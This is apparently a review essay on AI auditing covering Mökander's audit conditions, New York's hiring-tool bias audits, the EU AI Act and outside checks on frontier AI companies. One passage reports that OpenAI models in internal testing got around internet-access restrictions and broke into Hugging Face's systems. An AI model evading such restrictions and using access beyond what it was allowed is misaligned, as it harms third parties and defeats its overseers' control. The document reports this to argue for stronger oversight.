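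Sekwenz and colleagues propose combining statistics with law. Auditors would draw samples suited to each risk, at least two people would judge every item against the relevant legal rules, and a panel of experts would settle disagreements.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, calls for auditors with expertise in testing, safety, security and governance, which assumes that narrow and broad work belong together. It also does more than the 2023 design to address critics' worries about independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Outsiders might still see only a summary or a redacted report, while the full version would go to the company's board and executives and sometimes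 to regulators.

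## What audits can and cannot achieve

Mökander expects AI audits to bring several benefits. An auditor who examines a system early can find a fault before it harms anyone. Audit records show who made each decision, so people know whom to hold responsible. A regular procedure can also build trust, a lesson he drew from financial audits.

Mökander sets five conditions for a workable audit. It should be structured and transparent, have a clearly defined scope and baseline, combine narrow and broad methods, include continuous monitoring, and be done by independent auditors from outside the company.

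Mökander warns that even an audit that meets all five conditions has conceptual, technical, economic and institutional limits. He calls some of these limits intrinsic but does not list them in the survey. He and three colleagues described them in a 2021 article on ethics-based audits.

### Four kinds of limits

Conceptual limits come from disagreements about values. Suppose a city uses personal data to fit its services to each resident, which reduces their privacy somewhat. An auditor can check that the city weighed the benefit against the loss of privacy and explained its choice publicly, but cannot establish that it chose correctly. Mökander and his colleagues thought that neither new technology nor a political decision would easily remove conceptual limits, so these are presumably the intrinsic ones.

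Technical limits may shrink as research advances. Many software teams change their products so often that an auditor's report may describe a version no longer in use. Tools that record a program's state during development help a little, but the auditor still cannot vouch for future versions.

Audits also have economic limits. Their costs burden small companies more than large ones, and any company with enough at stake has a reason to cheat. The 2021 article gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software in its diesel cars to manipulate their emissions during official tests.

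Audits face institutional limits when auditors lack information or have no one to back them if a company withholds it. An auditor who does not know the applicants' race, for instance, cannot tell whether a hiring tool disadvantages a racial group. Mökander and his colleagues suggested a public agency that would approve certain AI systems, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. They also wanted both the auditor and the system's owner to lose their licences if the system failed. That would discourage lenient audits, but it would require creating a licensing scheme first.

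### Sloane, Engler and Bandy

Mona Sloane, one of three critics from 2021 whom Mökander cites, feared that toothless audits would legitimise harmful systems. She also argued that audits are not independent enough when technology companies commission them. Mökander reports her proposed remedy, a set of standards for how to audit. Standards would rule out the weakest audits, but even with standards and the outside auditors Mökander demands, a company could still pick a lenient auditor.

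Alex Engler argued that companies can refuse auditors access to their data and models unless a law for their sector requires it. But narrow audits often need no permission, and legislators can require access, as the EU has since done for large platforms with the Digital Services Act. Engler's objection is therefore a stronger reason to pass such laws than to reject auditing.

Jack Bandy argued that outsiders can hardly check audit claims because there are no agreed standards. Mökander's conditions help with any single audit, because a transparent report with a clear baseline lets readers see what the auditor checked. But two companies could still pick different baselines and both advertise that they passed.

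Mökander says people should take these objections seriously, but largely leaves them open. He points out that claims about the limits of auditing did not yet have empirical support, and admits that the same was true of claims about its benefits. His own five conditions are sensible lessons from accounting and safety engineering, but in 2023 there was also little evidence that AI audits that met them worked better than audits that did not.

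### The AstraZeneca audit

Some of the earliest evidence comes from an ethics audit of AstraZeneca that an outside firm carried out in 2021 and Mökander observed over 12 months.

Mökander and his supervisor, Luciano Floridi, found that AstraZeneca's main difficulties were those of running any large organisation. The company had to get scattered departments to follow the same standards, decide what the audit should cover, and persuade staff to change how they worked. It also struggled to measure what the audit had achieved.

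The study shows that a multinational company can undergo an ethics audit. It is much weaker evidence that the audit improved any AI system, because it covered only one company and had no similar unaudited company for comparison. AstraZeneca had also volunteered, and volunteers are probably more willing to change than companies that a regulator forces to take part. In the thesis as a whole, Mökander concludes that well-designed ethics audits help organisations find and reduce "some of the ethical risks", which is about as much as a single case can support.

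### New York's hiring law

Mökander called New York City's Local Law 144 the most mature government regulation of its kind, and researchers have since studied its results in some detail. The law, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool. The audit reports the same ratio of selection rates as the screening-tool example.

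The law sets no minimum for this ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool however badly it scores. These checks are barely audits by Mökander's definition, because there is no baseline for a tool to fail. The city relied instead on publicity, which could let applicants avoid employers with biased tools and so give employers a reason to buy fairer ones.

Job applicants can use audit results only if they can find them. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023. The students, who were earning course credit, spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on job sites. Most job seekers would give up much sooner. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

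The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. The researchers wrote to the employers and 26 replied, of whom 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The sample over-represented employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for shops or warehouses.

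Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law, whereas the city's fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and employers risk it only if the violation is detected.

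In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results from a larger collection. Of the 116 audits they found, published up to early November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios. The 386 ratios in that figure came from 13 reports, about 30 in each, so the nine low ones could have come from as many as nine reports.

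The published ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio is 40% / 50% = 0.80, which just passes. Now suppose all 20 were women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 120 women, or 33%, and the ratio drops to 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.0.

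Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of applicants with missing data, and 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Many of the passes are less certain than they appear, though neither figure measures how many tools fail the rule.

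Some audits provided little evidence about the employer's tool. An auditor may pool data from several employers, so the report on one company's website may include few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the test data were applicant scores from a random number generator, which provide no evidence of how the tool treats women. The city's rules allow much of this. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

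In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) reports on interviews with auditors and other experts, conducted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Data & Society, an American non-profit. She concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Auditors struggled to get data, partly because employers usually rent their tools from vendors, on whom the law places no duty. But she credits the law with giving auditors a standard test. Auditors also said that it had prompted some companies to adopt wider safeguards, though they have an interest in believing this.

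New York City did little to enforce Local Law 144. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes a review by the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. (DCI sells the bias audits that the law requires.) City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while DiNapoli's team found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. DiNapoli's office explained in his newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, that the city had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits.

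The city has promised to be more proactive. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect tougher enforcement from the responsible department, which has more money and staff under a new commissioner. More inspectors would find more missing audits, but employers could still argue that their tools fall outside the law's definition.

Local Law 144 meets too few of Mökander's five conditions to be a fair test of them. Its audits are narrow and annual, their scope is uncertain, and they have no pass mark. The law puts the most emphasis on independence, but the results suggest that independence achieves little without the other conditions. An honest outside auditor can do little if an employer sets the report aside or never commissions an audit.

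### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The survey is inconsistent about which high-risk systems need an outside assessor. Article 43 of the EU's 2024 AI Act settles the question. For most of the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider alone checks its system. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess themselves if they have fully applied official standards; otherwise they need an outside assessor. Products such as medical devices follow the existing rules for their sector, which often require an outside assessor.

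The screening tool would therefore need an independent auditor in New York but not in the EU. Its European provider would, however, have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight that New York's law does not contain. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

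### Outside checks on the leading AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly decided for themselves what outsiders may examine. Outside assessors usually test what a model can do and, increasingly, whether it tends to deceive. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that these assessors pay comparatively little attention to how the company manages risk, and that companies often update a system without letting anyone reassess it. In Mökander's terms, these checks are mostly narrow and seldom continuous.

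Auditors with good access to a model may still be restricted in what they can publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out the terms for outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. They could examine early versions of the model, including some without the usual safeguards, which were not available through an ordinary account. But they worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish their pre-release findings, while anyone who tested the released model independently could publish freely. This difference is much what critics of paid audits would expect.

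Tests of a finished model also miss what happens inside the company. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) uses this incident to argue that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies, with much the same access to staff, documents and internal systems as an employee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026 and later investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. Embedded assessments are close to the broad audit that Mökander wanted, and the incident is a good argument for them because the harm came from models in internal testing.

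Finding a danger is of limited use if the company does nothing about it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluations of leading AI models. They classed 211 as possible safety hazards in an identifiable model or company, and 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response. A response counted only if the company announced a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and binding action in only one case.

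Companies may have acted on some of the warnings in the 86%, because a company that quietly repaired a fault, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluators, would count as having made no response. Most of the evaluations were also not audits in Mökander's sense. But he wants audits to make companies accountable, and outsiders cannot hold a company to account if they cannot see whether it made repairs.

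The latest plan for outside audits comes from the US government. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Under the dates they agreed on December 3, each company is to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year (Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). An independent committee of each company's board will then aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review whether the company has kept to the accord.

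Each company will hire its own auditor, so it will presumably choose and pay the firm that judges it. None of the dated commitments covers what the auditor may access, whether the public will see the findings, or what happens if they are bad. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, and a law could settle these questions.

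The auditors may also start work before there is a baseline to check against, because the companies must hire them by December 31 but have until January 31 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. The companies being audited will write those standards themselves.
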